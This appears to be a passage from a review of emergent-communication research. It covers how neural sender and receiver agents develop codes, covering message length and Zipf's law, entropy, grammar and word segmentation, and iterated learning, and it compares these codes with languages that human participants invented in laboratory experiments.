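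To find the cause, they examined networks before training. An untrained sender picks symbols at random. This produces Zipf's law if the alphabet is small, because short strings are the most likely to come up and the frequent inputs tend to get them first. So a sender with a small alphabet starts out close to the human pattern and loses it during training. Some researchers have argued from the same effect of random choice that the law in human languages needs no explanation in terms of effort.

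The preference for length comes from the receiver. Chaabouni and colleagues fed various codes to untrained receivers and measured how far apart the messages ended up in the network's internal space. The agents' long messages were further apart than words from human languages, so an untrained receiver can tell them apart more easily. The sender isn't penalized for extra symbols, so nothing counteracts this preference. People may also prefer longer messages when these take no more effort to produce, as they did in a 2017 experiment by Kanwal and colleagues that Chaabouni and colleagues cite.

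Most of the extra length was padding. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, replaced symbols one at a time with random ones and checked whether the receiver's answer changed. Only 11 percent of the symbols, about three per message, made any difference, and these were at the very end. When the researchers counted only those symbols, frequent inputs did have shorter messages, as in an efficient code.

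### Lazy senders and impatient receivers

The most direct remedy is to penalize the sender for each symbol. Chaabouni and colleagues added α|m| to the training loss, where |m| is the message length and α sets the size of the penalty. With α at 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.22 symbols and the code followed Zipf's law. The messages were still about twice as long as English words, since the thousand most frequent English words average 3.68 characters when weighted by frequency. Training also became slower and failed more often, because a high penalty makes the sender less likely to try the long messages that help a receiver learn.

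Rita and colleagues dealt with this by making the price depend on how often the agents succeeded:

α = (accuracy)⁴⁵ / 10

The penalty per symbol is about 0.0009 at 90 percent accuracy and about 0.064 at 99 percent, so the agents could use long messages while they worked out a code and came under pressure to shorten them only once it worked. The second change was an "impatient" receiver that guesses after every symbol instead of waiting for the end. Its training error is the average over all these guesses, so this error is lowest when the sender puts the informative symbols first.

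With both changes, the lengths came close to those of human words. The human figures are averages for the thousand most frequent words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish:

| Code | Average length | Average weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| Lazy sender, impatient receiver | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Human languages | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Ideal code | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Rita and colleagues then tried each change alone. An impatient receiver was enough to make frequent messages shorter than rare ones, but messages stayed long overall. The adjustable length penalty alone had almost no effect. With an ordinary receiver, the useful symbols were at the end, so shortening the message lowered accuracy, which lowered the penalty again. In the earlier result, a length penalty alone produced Zipf's law because the penalty was fixed and did not fall when the agents failed.

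Both pressures have human counterparts, since speaking takes effort and listeners start interpreting a sentence before it is finished. The experiment makes it more plausible that such pressures shaped human words, but the researchers chose the pressures to produce a pattern they already had in mind. The earlier result may matter more to someone trying to build agents that talk like people, because a basic property of human language was reversed until researchers identified what was missing and added it.

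### Messages that carry no more than the task needs

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found a resemblance to human language that arose without such a fix. Human vocabularies tend to leave out distinctions that add little to accuracy. For example, most languages have different words for grandmothers and grandfathers, but few have different words for a mother's mother and a father's mother.

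The researchers measured how many distinctions a code makes by the entropy of its messages:

H(m) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

Here p(m) is the proportion of cases in which the sender uses message m. Two equally common messages have an entropy of 1 bit, eight have 3 bits and 256 have 8 bits.

In their main game, the sender saw a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The receiver saw the last k digits and had to produce the whole number. Suppose the number is 173, or 10101101, and the receiver sees the last five digits, 01101. The sender could use a separate symbol for each of the 256 numbers, which gives an entropy of 8 bits. But the receiver lacks only the first three digits, 101, and eight symbols are enough to convey any three digits, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. In general, the entropy of a successful code is between 8 − k and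 8 bits.

Either extreme earns the full reward, yet the agents consistently ended up near the minimum. The sender always saw all eight digits, but it conveyed more of them only when the receiver needed more. This happened with every training method the researchers tried, and also in a second game, in which the sender saw two handwritten digits and the receiver had to assign them to a class, with the number of classes ranging from 2 to 100. The one exception came when the receiver already had the whole number. The minimum was then zero, but the messages still varied with the number. The receiver did just as well when the researchers shuffled the messages, so it had been ignoring them and there was no communication to simplify.

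During training, the entropy fell if it began above the minimum and rose if it began below. Kharitonov and colleagues think the agents settle near the minimum because the sender and receiver have to agree on each extra distinction. The effect was stronger when the messages used in training were closer to discrete symbols. Discrete channels also made it harder for the networks to memorize wrong answers. When the researchers assigned all the training labels at random, networks joined by a continuous channel learned nearly all of them within 150 passes through the data, while networks joined by a nearly discrete channel were still below 20 percent accuracy after 200. This suggests that a discrete code might have advantages even for creatures with only a few things to say.

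This is consistent with the 30-symbol messages, because entropy depends on how many different messages there are and how often the sender uses each, not on how long they are. It also helps to explain the noise result. Naming one of 500 equally common concepts takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), whereas telling two pictures apart can take as little as 1. Agents that convey only what the task requires will therefore not invent words for dogs and cats unless they need them. People share this tendency, but in a simple game it makes the agents' meanings less like ours.

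Emergent languages tend to stay near the minimum entropy their task requires, but not always. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) generated many languages by varying the settings of the game and the networks. Entropy and task success were correlated (0.57 in one search), but many languages had more entropy than their accuracy required. People also often accept a vague word to keep the vocabulary small. Kharitonov and colleagues could not show whether agents do the same, because they analyzed only agents with almost perfect accuracy.

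The 2025 study found a clear difference between symbol frequencies in the emergent languages and word frequencies in human languages. Human languages have a long tail of rare words. In the emergent languages, the common symbols had fairly similar frequencies, and beyond them frequency dropped abruptly to almost zero. Agents in a small world with few rare things may not have much use for rare words.

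### Looking for grammar

Human grammar nests phrases, often recursively, so that a phrase contains another of the same kind, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish". *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) looked for word classes and nested phrases using programs that linguists had developed to infer a grammar from unlabeled sentences.

Their agents played a referential game with small pictures of objects that varied in shape, color, size and position. The researchers limited messages to 3, 5 or 10 symbols and vocabularies to 6, 13 or 27. One program divided each message into nested groups, and another gave groups the same label if this made the grammar and the messages shorter to write down. For comparison, the researchers applied the same programs to random strings, the agents' messages with the symbols shuffled, and artificial languages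 with a simple grammar.

A useful grammar should accept new messages from the same language and reject strings that don't belong to it. For messages of up to five symbols, the programs found only a trivial grammar that accepted any string of three (or five) symbols. Languages with ten-symbol messages were more regular. With a vocabulary of 27 symbols, the grammar accepted 96 percent of new messages but only 1 percent of random ones. It needed 192 groups of symbols to describe the language, compared with 441 for random strings, 262 for shuffled messages and two for the artificial language.

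The order of symbols followed rules, but few that a linguist would recognize. Nearly every word class contained a single symbol, as if English put "dog" and "cat" in separate classes. Almost none of the grammars had recursive rules, but this does not show that networks are unable to invent recursion. The agents had little reason to develop it in this game, because describing a picture of one object does not require a phrase within a phrase.

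Word classes may also be nearly absent because the symbols are closer to letters than to words, as van der Wal and colleagues suggest. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) similarly compares studying syntax before finding the morphemes, the smallest units with a meaning, to asking what grammatical role the letter C has in English. If the symbols are like letters, researchers should look for words before studying grammar.

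### Words inside messages

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed a way to find boundaries between words or their parts without knowing their meanings. Within a word, the sounds heard so far usually restrict which sound can come next, but almost any sound can follow the end of a word. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* illustrates the method with "he's quicker". If 14 different sounds could follow the first part of "he", 29 could follow the whole word, and no more than 29 could follow the sound after it, Harris would place a boundary after "he".

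The modern version replaces the count with an entropy:

h(s) = −Σ P(x | s) log₂ P(x | s)

where s is the string so far and P(x | s) is the probability that x comes next. If only one symbol can follow, h is 0, and if eight are equally likely, it is 3 bits. The program marks a boundary where h rises by more than a chosen amount.

This program also divides random strings into pieces, so finding boundaries does not establish that an emergent language has words. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023) concluded in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* that the boundaries in emergent languages were not meaningful. One way to check whether the segments are like words relies on what the linguist André Martinet called double articulation: words have meanings, but their separate sounds do not. If the segments are like words, similarities between messages should match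 similarities between their meanings more closely when the messages are compared segment by segment than when they are compared symbol by symbol.

The follow-up, Ueda and Taniguchi's *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023), traces the problem to an assumption in the usual way of training agents. They rewrite the goal of the game in a form that is standard for networks that compress data:

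E[log R(x | m)] − β · KL(S(m | x) ‖ P(m))

The first term is high when the receiver R recovers the input x from the message m. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for choosing messages with a distribution that differs from P(m), the prior probability of each message before the sender has seen anything. A game can have an implicit prior even if none is specified. A prior that treats all messages as equally probable favors long ones because there are more of them. With the alphabet of 40 and the limit of 30 symbols in the earlier experiments, about 97 percent of possible messages have the maximum length. A fixed penalty per symbol amounts to a prior in which each additional symbol makes a message less probable by the same factor.

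Ueda and Taniguchi report that a more suitable prior produced more natural segments. Their framework covers both the effect of a length penalty and the search for words, but researchers still have to choose the prior, much as Rita and colleagues had to choose their pressures.

Gilberti and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, studied inflection, the way words change form to express grammatical information, as when "walk" becomes "walked". They extracted word-like units using Harris's method and byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges symbols that often occur side by side. They compared the agents' codes with human languages on two properties. In concatenative inflection, a word's parts are joined in sequence, as in "walk-ed" but not "sang". In fusion, one part expresses several things, as when the "-o" of Spanish "hablo"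 ("I speak") marks the first person, the singular and the present tense.

Agents formed more concatenative codes under a constraint that imitated ease of pronunciation. They also tended to fuse grammatical attributes, as human languages do. However, the emergent languages still had much lower topographic similarity than the natural ones.

The table sorts the features by what it took to produce them. "Added pressure" means a change to the game or the training beyond a reward for success.

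| Feature of human language | Result in emergent languages |
|---|---|
| Few distinctions beyond those the task needs | Found unaided, with exceptions |
| Rules for the order of symbols | Found unaided, but only in longer messages |
| Fusion of grammatical attributes | Found unaided |
| Consistent messages for general concepts | Found only under added pressure, and weaker with photographs |
| Shorter messages for frequent meanings | Found only under added pressure; standard agents reversed the pattern |
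| Word-like segments | More natural under added pressure |
| Concatenative inflection | Stronger under added pressure |
| A long tail of rare words | Not found |
| Word classes with several members | Almost never found |
| Recursive phrases | Almost never found, in games that did not call for them |

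## Experiments on what makes invented languages more human-like

A reward for success does not favor a compositional code over any other code that works, so researchers have looked for pressures that do. Kottur and colleagues got agents to use separate symbols for attribute values by limiting the vocabulary and removing one agent's memory. A penalty for each symbol helped produce short messages for frequent meanings. Many later experiments use a different constraint, taken from human life, that each generation has to learn its language from the one before.

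### Generations of learners

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted iterated learning to neural networks that play a referential game. Their world had 64 objects, one for each combination of eight colors and eight shapes, and in the simplest setting the messages were two symbols long with a vocabulary of eight. One generation goes as follows:

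1. The program replaces both agents with untrained ones.
2. The new sender studies pairs of objects and messages that the previous sender produced. It sees one random pair at a time, and training makes that message more probable for that object. The lessons stop after a fixed number of rounds.
3. The new receiver practices with the new sender, and only the receiver's weights change.
4. The two agents play the game together and both learn from their successes.
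5. The sender produces a message for every object, and the program saves these as lessons for the next generation.

Step 2 favors structure because networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. When a sender learns that the message for a blue circle is *ab*, it also becomes more likely to start its message for a blue box with *a*, because the two objects differ in only one attribute. This makes the sender better at naming the box in a compositional code where the first letter gives the color, but worse in a mixed code where the blue box is *ba*.

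A sender partway through its lessons has therefore learned the regular parts of the code better than the exceptions. When Ren and colleagues trained a sender on a poorly structured code, the topographic similarity of its messages rose above that of the lessons, then fell back to the lessons' level as the sender memorized the exceptions. Stopping the lessons early preserves the gain, and the next generation starts from the improved code.

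The number of rounds has to be neither too small nor too large. These are the averages for the last ten of 80 generations:

| Rounds of study per generation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.84 |

After 100 rounds the sender had learned almost nothing, and after 8,000 it copied its predecessor too closely. Agents that were never reset scored about 0.3. In older versions of iterated learning, the learner encounters only some of the meanings and has to guess how to express the rest. In this experiment, each object comes up about 31 times on average in 2,000 rounds, so the learner lacks practice rather than exposure to some of the meanings.

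Step 4 is needed because the easiest language to learn uses the same message for everything. Such a language fails in the game, so playing removes it. When Ren and colleagues drew more than half of the lessons from a one-message language, the agents still developed a structured code. Learning favours simplicity and the game favours expressiveness, the two pressures that Fedorenko and colleagues think shaped human grammar.

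The agents also became much better at describing new objects. With eight of the 64 objects held back, they succeeded on 85 percent of tests with those objects, compared with 14 percent for agents that were never reset. With half the objects held back, the figures were 56 and 10 percent. Across many settings, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.93 with success on new objects.

Resets in a small world therefore achieved much of what Chaabouni and colleagues had achieved with a larger one. But resets worked less well when more codes were possible. With two-symbol messages, average topographic similarity fell from 0.99 with a vocabulary of eight to 0.79 with a vocabulary of 72.

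### New receivers for the same sender

A sender that is never replaced might still develop a code that is easy to teach if it has to keep teaching new receivers. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, trained one sender with 50 receivers in turn, replacing the receiver every 6,000 training steps. The world had 32 objects, and the receiver chose among five. The study compared 1,000 of these runs with 1,000 in which the sender kept the same receiver.

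Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with new receivers and fell to 0.51 without them. Newcomers also learned the resulting languages faster. The difference is reliable because of the large number of runs, but it is small, and most of the languages were still far from fully compositional.

Li and Bowling expected a group of receivers with different amounts of experience to strengthen the effect, but the group weakened it. Topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56 when they replaced the ten receivers one at a time, but rose to 0.59 again when they replaced all ten at once.

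The likely explanation is the bonus that training gives the sender for varying its choices. When the only receiver is replaced, success drops from around 90 percent to 20 percent, which is chance. The old messages now bring little reward, so the bonus has more influence and the sender tries other messages, some of which the new receiver learns more easily. When one receiver in ten is replaced, success drops only to about 82 percent, and the sender has little reason to change. With half the bonus, the sender explored too little for new receivers to have a noticeable effect, and Li and Bowling chose the larger bonus for their main experiments.

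Children join a community where nearly everyone already speaks the language. This is closer to gradual replacement, where the effect was weakest, so the result is harder to apply to human history. Ren and colleagues also found that resetting only the receiver brought no clear improvement on new objects, whereas resetting only the sender raised success to 60 percent when they held back eight objects. Having to learn a code may therefore improve its structure more than having to teach it, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

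### Bandwidth and the size of the network

Limiting what agents can send or remember might also push them to build messages from reusable parts, though a channel can be too narrow. Bailey and colleagues conclude from their survey that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is "clearly necessary" for compositionality.

In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used binary messages to describe combinations of six attributes with ten possible values each. Twenty digits are enough to give each of the million combinations its own message, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A code that describes each attribute separately needs 24 digits, four per attribute, because three digits can distinguish only eight values. With 20 to 23 digits, a code that gives every combination its own message must include at least one digit that depends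 on more than one attribute.

A holistic code saves space in the message but takes more memory than a compositional one. To describe 25 objects that combine five colors with five shapes, a sender has to store 25 entries with a holistic code but only ten with a compositional code, one for each color and each shape. Resnick and colleagues therefore expected compositional codes from networks large enough to learn the rules but too small to memorize all the examples.

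The experiments confirmed the lower limits. No network solved the task with 20 digits or fewer. Larger networks could solve it with slightly fewer than 24 digits by mixing attributes, while the smallest networks that succeeded needed a channel wide enough for a compositional code. At every network size above a minimum of about 72,000 parameters, at least one run with 24 digits produced a perfectly compositional code.

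The experiment did not find the upper limit on network size. One network with 971,400 parameters memorized its examples, scoring 100 percent on them and 0 percent on new combinations, but networks with up to 1.5 million parameters usually generalized. Resnick and colleagues suggest that even the largest networks may have been too small to memorize so many combinations, or that their design was biased towards compositional codes. The experiment is good evidence that a compositional code needs enough bandwidth and a large enough network, but it doesn't show that making networks larger destroys compositionality.

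### Receivers that memorize

How long a receiver trains may matter more than its size. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the error in a reconstruction game is the sum of two parts:

L = H(X | M) + E[ KL( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ) ]

X is the object and M is the message. After message m, the receiver assigns probabilities ρ(· | m) to the objects, and the best possible receiver for this sender would assign ρ*(· | m). The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for the best receiver, and it is zero if every message identifies one object. The second term is the extra error the actual receiver makes, averaged over messages.

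Suppose a sender uses each message equally often for two objects. The best receiver gives each object a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the actual receiver gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the second term adds about 0.74 bits. The sender can reduce the first term by using clearer messages and the second by using messages that its receiver interprets more accurately. The second term therefore pushes the sender toward a code that is easy to learn. When Rita and colleagues removed this term from the sender's training, accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 points.

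In ordinary training, this pressure stops being useful. The agents trained on only 4,000 of a million possible objects. The first term fell to nearly zero for both familiar and new objects, so the messages were unambiguous. The second term kept falling for familiar objects but rose for new ones, because the receiver was memorizing the examples. The sender was then adapting its code to a receiver that no longer needed general rules.

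To prevent this, the researchers restarted the receiver after every change to the sender and trained it only until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. This is slow, so they also tried standard ways of discouraging memorization. The score for new objects below is the average share of attributes that a newly trained receiver got right:

| How the receiver learned | Score on new objects | Topographic similarity |
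|---|---|---|
| Continuously, as usual | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with the best combination of standard measures | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Restarted and stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Applying the same measures to the sender did not bring similar improvements. The result may also explain why resets help in other experiments, because a new receiver has not memorized anything yet.

When the researchers varied how long the receiver trained, topographic similarity and success on new objects rose and fell together. Chaabouni and colleagues had found almost no such relation, and the researchers suggest this is because ordinary training produces only a narrow range of languages, whose receivers have all memorized too much. This may be part of the explanation, but in Chaabouni and colleagues' study, even the languages that generalized almost perfectly varied widely in topographic similarity.

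In games with photographs, stopping the receiver's training early helped agents communicate about new pictures but had no clear effect on the structure of their languages. Agents trained on 1 percent of the usual training set scored 0.39 on new pictures of faces with ordinary receivers and 0.69 with receivers whose training stopped early. For a wider range of photographs, the scores were 0.51 and 0.64. These gains did not correlate with gains in topographic similarity, a measure of structure.

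### Harder games

A task that requires finer distinctions might produce a better language without special treatment of the agents. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (*Emergent Communication at Scale*, 2022) criticized the usual practice of shrinking the game or the agents until a desired property appears. They used collections of 200,000 and 1.4 million photographs and allowed about 10 trillion possible messages.

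Success in a game with few candidates can hide large differences between codes. When the receiver had to choose among 16 photographs, all the agents compared were right more than 99.7 percent of the time. When it had to choose among 1,024, agents trained with 64 candidates were right 87 percent of the time, those trained with 256 were right 93 percent, and those trained with 1,024 were right 96 percent.

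Agents were also more difficult to train on harder games. Raising the number of candidates from 20 to 1,024 lowered average training accuracy from 98.9 to 76.0 percent, with large differences between runs. Penalizing the sender for changing its behavior too quickly raised the average with 1,024 candidates to 98.3 percent. Some failures in the field may therefore result from unstable training and have little to do with communication.

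Better performance with 1,024 candidates does not show that the messages were more like human language. Topographic similarity did not correlate with accuracy on new photographs, and the researchers concluded that it was an inadequate measure of compositionality for such images. They instead measured how easily new receivers could use the messages for other tasks, such as classifying or reconstructing the images. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but a code could pass it without resembling English at all.

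### Larger populations

Studies of human languages and experiments with people suggest that larger communities develop more systematic languages. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues found "little to no systematic benefit" from increasing the number of neural agents. They got more robust languages when the most successful sender in a small group taught the others, and when receivers voted on the answer.

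In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) examined why population size alone had so little effect on language structure. They used 256 objects with four attributes and paired senders and receivers at random. In the usual design, all agents have the same network architecture, learn at the same speed and meet each partner equally often. Larger populations of this kind did not develop more structured languages.

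The researchers then varied how often each agent updated its weights after a game. In small populations, the structure of the language depended strongly on how fast the sender learned relative to the receiver, not on their absolute speeds. A population of identical agents lacks these differences, so enlarging it adds partners but no new pressure on the language. When the researchers gave agents varied learning speeds, larger populations did produce more structured languages, and results varied less between runs.

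People also commonly differ in how fast they learn, so this is a plausible factor that the simulations lacked. But it doesn't establish why larger human communities have more systematic languages, because people also differ in many other ways and choose whom they talk to. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) reports that a 2023 study found another way to benefit from a population, by separating the training of agent pairs so that partners could not adapt too closely to each other.

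In most of these populations, each agent only sends or only receives, and nothing forces the senders to agree. The agents in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* take both roles, and each uses one set of internal representations to produce and understand symbols. An agent learns only from what it sees, the symbols it exchanges, and whether the game succeeded, so no training signal passes directly from one agent's network into another's. After receiving a symbol, an agent also practices producing it.

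The experiments make it possible to separate the effects of these features. After two million games with photographs of faces, this was how often two agents chose the same symbol for the same scene:

| Design | Same symbol |
|---|---|
| Separate senders and receivers | 14% |
| Separate senders and receivers, with imitation | 19% |
| Agents that take both roles | 68% |
| Agents that take both roles, with imitation | 83% |

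Having each agent both speak and listen made the largest difference. An agent that uses the same representations for both roles becomes more likely to use a symbol once it understands it. Longer training did not make separate senders agree. When both kinds of population had trained until they succeeded in 95 percent of games, agents with both roles chose the same symbol 74 percent of the time, and separate senders only 16 percent.

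The method also worked in much larger populations. In a game with photographs of everyday scenes, agreement stayed at 91 to 92 percent in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, while success fell from 99 to 96 percent. When agents imitated each other more, their code for colors had fewer symbols and they used them more consistently, which helps to explain why newcomers learned it faster. But each message was a single symbol, so the experiments provide no evidence about how a population might come to combine words.

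### Simple concepts before combinations

Researchers can teach agents to find the parts first, rather than rely on a general pressure to produce them. In "Composition through Decomposition" (*CTD*), Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) divided training into two stages.

In the first stage, the sender describes several targets that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its internal representations of the targets, which emphasizes what they have in common. It then converts the average into symbols using a codebook, a list of vectors that each stand for one symbol. The sender uses the vectors closest to the average, and training adjusts them. In the second stage, the sender uses the same codebook to describe combinations that were absent from training, such as "blue triangle".

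The table gives the accuracy on new combinations for agents that skipped the first stage, agents that had only the first stage, and agents that had both:

| Input | Combinations only | Single concepts only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of colored shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| Pictures resembling QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

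The results in the second column are the most impressive. Agents that had practiced only with single concepts could describe combinations without further training. Each symbol also matched exactly one human concept for the attribute lists and the colored shapes. The first stage brought no advantage for the QR-code pictures, which encode attributes in patterns with no visible parts. Agents without it succeeded almost perfectly using a code that bore little relation to the attributes, which is another case of generalization without readable words.

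The method depends on a lot of prior knowledge. Carmeli and colleagues set the vocabulary size to the number of concepts in the data and the message length to the number of concepts in each phrase. They also used labels to choose targets that shared a concept. When the first stage used one target instead of several, compositionality scores for the attribute lists fell to nearly random levels. Results were much weaker for ordinary photographs with several objects. The researchers acknowledge that a sender would ultimately have to find suitable concepts for itself.

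### Whether the structure emerged or the researchers designed it

In all these experiments, researchers chose a change they hoped would make the language more structured, then adjusted it until it worked. Ren and colleagues identified a suitable range for the number of lessons, and Li and Bowling picked a bonus large enough for the effect to appear. The researchers can therefore seem to have designed the structure themselves.

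One reply is that a pressure can favor structure without specifying it. In the 64-object world with the smallest vocabulary, only about three billion of the roughly 10⁸⁹ perfect codes give each attribute its own position. Resets don't specify which symbol should stand for red, or that any symbol should stand for a color, yet the agents' codes came very close to having this structure. Resets also greatly improved success on objects that neither agent had seen, which the lessons did not directly reward.

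Rita, Pietquin and colleagues go further and argue that compositional codes can arise by trial and error without any constraint from the environment. On this view, the usual training is artificial because it lets receivers memorize, and preventing that only removes an obstacle. This is a fair description of their experiment, but their best languages reached a topographic similarity of only about 0.4, so removing the obstacle evidently leaves much of the structure of a fully compositional code unexplained.

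The inputs are stronger evidence that compositionality depends on how the experiment is designed. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, each object was a list of numbers with separate places for color and shape. A blue circle and a blue box therefore shared part of their input before the agents exchanged any messages, and compositional codes were easier to learn because of that similarity. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) varied the input format. The agents communicated how many there were of each of two kinds of object. Iterated learning produced compositional codes when the input listed the two numbers side by side, and largely regular ones when it was an image. With a third format, called a "bag", no compositional code developed. The agents went through the same kind of iterated learning with each format, so the pressure to be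 learnable was not enough without a suitable representation.

A researcher who supplies separate color and shape values has already solved part of the problem that a child or a robot with a camera would face. The resulting codes are still not trivial, because the agents have to turn structure in the input into structure in the messages. People also perceive a world that their senses and brains have already organized. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 18 used only ready-made lists of properties, 11 used only images or other raw input, and five used both. Most also used small networks and small worlds.

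Emergence and design therefore differ in degree, depending on how much of the result the researcher has to specify. Resets specify very little about the language, although the input may specify a good deal. Composition through Decomposition specifies the number of words, the length of the messages and which examples belong together, so most of the structure is designed. The agents contribute a symbol for each concept and the ability to use these symbols in new combinations.

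A scientist mainly cares whether people faced a similar pressure. Children learn from a limited number of examples, but it is harder to find a human counterpart for a listener whose memory is erased every time the speaker changes a habit.

An engineer might not care whether the structure emerged, as long as the language works, but the original argument for inventing languages assumed that a need to communicate would produce most of the structure. If engineers have to identify the concepts, sort the examples and choose the vocabulary, they could instead label the examples with English words and teach the agents those. Inventing a language would be more attractive if a general pressure, such as repeated learning, also produced messages with readable parts from ordinary photographs. So far, stopping receivers early and using more candidates have made agents better at identifying new photographs,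 but neither has reliably made the structure of their messages more like that of human language.

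## Comparisons with human participants

Languages that people develop in experiments are a fairer standard than English for a code that two networks invent by playing one game, because English took shape over many generations in a large community. Researchers give people a task similar to the networks' game, with a few pictures and made-up labels, and see what language they end up with. If that language has synonyms and exceptions, agents don't need a perfectly regular code to count as human-like.

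The experiments also test whether the simulations apply to people. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* gives two reasons they might not: human learners may not have the biases that researchers build into simulated ones, and structure might take far too long to appear outside a computer.

### Languages passed along chains of people

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked people to learn an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, moving horizontally, bouncing or spiraling. The first labels were random strings of two to four syllables, so a label gave no clue to its picture.

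Each participant saw about half the pictures with their labels, six times each, and then typed a label for each of the 27 pictures. The next participant learned from those answers, and so on for ten generations. Participants were trying to copy the language rather than improve it. None guessed that the labels came from another person, and many did not notice that the test included new pictures.

In all four chains, the language became easier to learn. Copying error, the average edit distance between one person's labels and the previous person's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, fell by an average of 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Late in some chains, people reproduced every label exactly, including those they had never seen, because the languages had shrunk from 27 different labels to between two and five. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally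 and *poi* anything that spiraled, while bouncing objects had a word for each shape. All four languages lost their color distinctions, and one participant concluded that color was not important to the aliens.

These languages were systematic, but their labels did not distinguish most of the pictures. In a second experiment, with four new chains, the researchers removed duplicate labels before each lesson, so if one label stood for several pictures, the next learner saw it with only one of them. This step stood in for the need to be understood, and the participants did not know about it.

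The final languages now had 12 to 23 different labels, and copying error still fell by 0.43. Some labels also developed meaningful parts. In one chain's ninth generation, each label had a piece for color, a piece for shape and a piece for motion. Labels for blue things began with *l*, for example, and labels for spiraling things ended in *pilu*. The one exception was *renana*, the label for a bouncing red circle.

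Neural iterated learning puts the same two pressures on a code, but Ren and colleagues' networks had much more practice with each object than these participants had with each picture.

### Small and large groups

The participants in these chains never talked to each other, but those in *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019) invented a language by using it together. This study's 144 participants, all native Dutch speakers, formed 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. They typed descriptions of unfamiliar shapes moving in various directions, without using Dutch or any other existing language. In each round they worked in pairs, taking turns describing a scene and picking out the one their partner described from a set of eight. They changed partners after every round. The number of scenes grew from eight to 23, which made it harder to rely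 on a separate name for each.

Many groups developed compositional languages. In one, *wowo-ik* described a particular shape moving up and to the right, with *wowo* for the shape, *i* for "up" and *k* for "right". Other groups divided directions like a clock face instead.

Structure increased faster in the larger groups. On a measure much like topographic similarity, the final score was about 0.11 higher in groups of eight than in groups of four. The larger groups also resembled each other more, while some small groups never got beyond holistic labels. By the end, members of large groups understood each other about as well as members of small ones, although each pair had worked together only twice, compared with at least four times in the small groups.

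Raviv and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. People in larger groups encountered more competing labels for the same scene, and the more variety there was in one round, the more structure increased in the next. How often partners had already met made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for variety. *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* (2015) had reached the opposite conclusion using a task in which people learned alone. The two results are compatible if variety matters mainly when people have to understand one another and can change the language.

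The experiment isolates group size better than a comparison of real languages can, because large communities also tend to have more adult learners and more contact with outsiders, and either could simplify a grammar. But eight people are a very small community. Raviv and colleagues expect the effect to hold at larger scales, and point out that a large community of signers developed a more systematic sign language than a small one did in the same time. That comparison, however, doesn't control for the other differences between communities.

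### What neural agents lacked

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, compared neural agents with people on three points. People learn compositional languages more easily, generalize better from them, and create more compositional languages in larger groups. Neural agents clearly matched people only on the first point. They could describe new combinations using codes that scored low for compositionality, and larger populations alone did not make their discrete codes more structured.

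The paper suggests that the agents lacked two human constraints. The first is limited memory. If everyone in Raviv and colleagues' groups had used private labels for the 23 scenes, a member of a group of four would have had to learn 69 labels from three partners, and a member of a group of eight would have had to learn 161 from seven. People can't easily memorize that many in one session, so a predictable system helps them. A network usually has enough parameters to store every partner's labels.

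Memory limits can shape even meaningless sequences. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, had people memorize and recall sequences one at a time, then gave the recalled versions to the next person. The task involved no communication, yet the sequences developed statistical properties like those of language. Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, explains that memory can have this effect because people are less likely to pass on the parts that are hard to learn.

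Galke and colleagues proposed limiting agents' capacity so that they cannot memorize a separate message for every meaning from every partner. Resnick and colleagues had earlier looked for an upper limit on capacity in single pairs of agents but did not find one.

The second constraint is that people both speak and listen. Of the 15 experiments that Galke and colleagues tabulated, only one had agents that alternated roles. Later evidence supports this part of the explanation, at least for single-symbol codes. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, having agents take both roles did the most to make a population share one code. Success also fell when two agents played many games in a row before changing partners.

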